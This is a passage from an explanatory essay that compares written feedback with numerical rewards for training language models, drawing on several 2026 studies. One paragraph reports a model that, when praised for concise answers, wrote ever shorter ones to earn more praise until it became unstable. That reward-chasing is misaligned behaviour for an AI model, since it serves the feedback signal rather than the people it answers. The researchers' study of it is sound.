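The mathematics also supports the defender. Luo and colleagues prove that their ideal policy maximizes a reward, the logarithm of the probability of praise, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. In the example above, the reward is ln 0.8 = −0.22 for a good answer and ln 0.05 = −3.00 for a bad one. Multiplying each original probability by exp(reward), as in the chat experiments with c set to 1, gives 64% again. Once the user has decided what praise to ask for, the method has the same goal as a scalar reward. But with text, the user can later ask for something different,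 such as a longer solution, without training a new model.

Avoiding scores doesn't prevent runaway behaviour either. When the praise included words like "concise", the model wrote shorter and shorter answers, received more praise for being concise, and became unstable. Luo and colleagues had to remove all comments about length.

The best reply from a defender of numerical rewards is that the problem comes from using only one number for a whole answer. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a method for instructions with 5 to 13 separate requirements, each with its own reward. Applying each reward only to the tokens it concerns raised scores on a test of new requirements by 2.4 and 3.2 points, compared with giving every token the sum of the rewards. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) describes a method that needs only a score for each whole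 answer. Its value function takes as input several other attempts at the same question, along with their scores. If the attempts that named Buzz Aldrin scored well and those that named Yuri Gagarin scored badly, the value function can locate the error in an answer without a written critique.

This reply is convincing when the model sometimes succeeds. When it almost never does, all its attempts get the same low score, so there is nothing to compare. A critique can still explain the mistake, which probably accounts for much of the gain on the logic puzzles, where the untrained model was right only 5.8% of the time. But the critic there was about 30 times the size of the learner, so the gain may have come from the larger model's knowledge as well as the form of the feedback.

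Other evidence for written feedback needs similar care. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) reports that a method that revises its own guesses won 73% of games of Twenty Questions with written feedback and 19% when the feedback was cut to a yes-or-no signal. Random guessing won 41%. Since the method did worse than chance with the yes-or-no signal, it was misusing that signal. The drop therefore overstates how much information was lost when the feedback was cut.

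Written feedback also has to come from someone who understands the failure. In *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, Ray and Goyal (2026) gave two small language models written advice for playing text games. Advice from people raised their success rate by 5 points. Advice that a program generated from records of the agents' own attempts did not reliably help, even when the records were more detailed, because it was hard to tell which decision had caused each failure.
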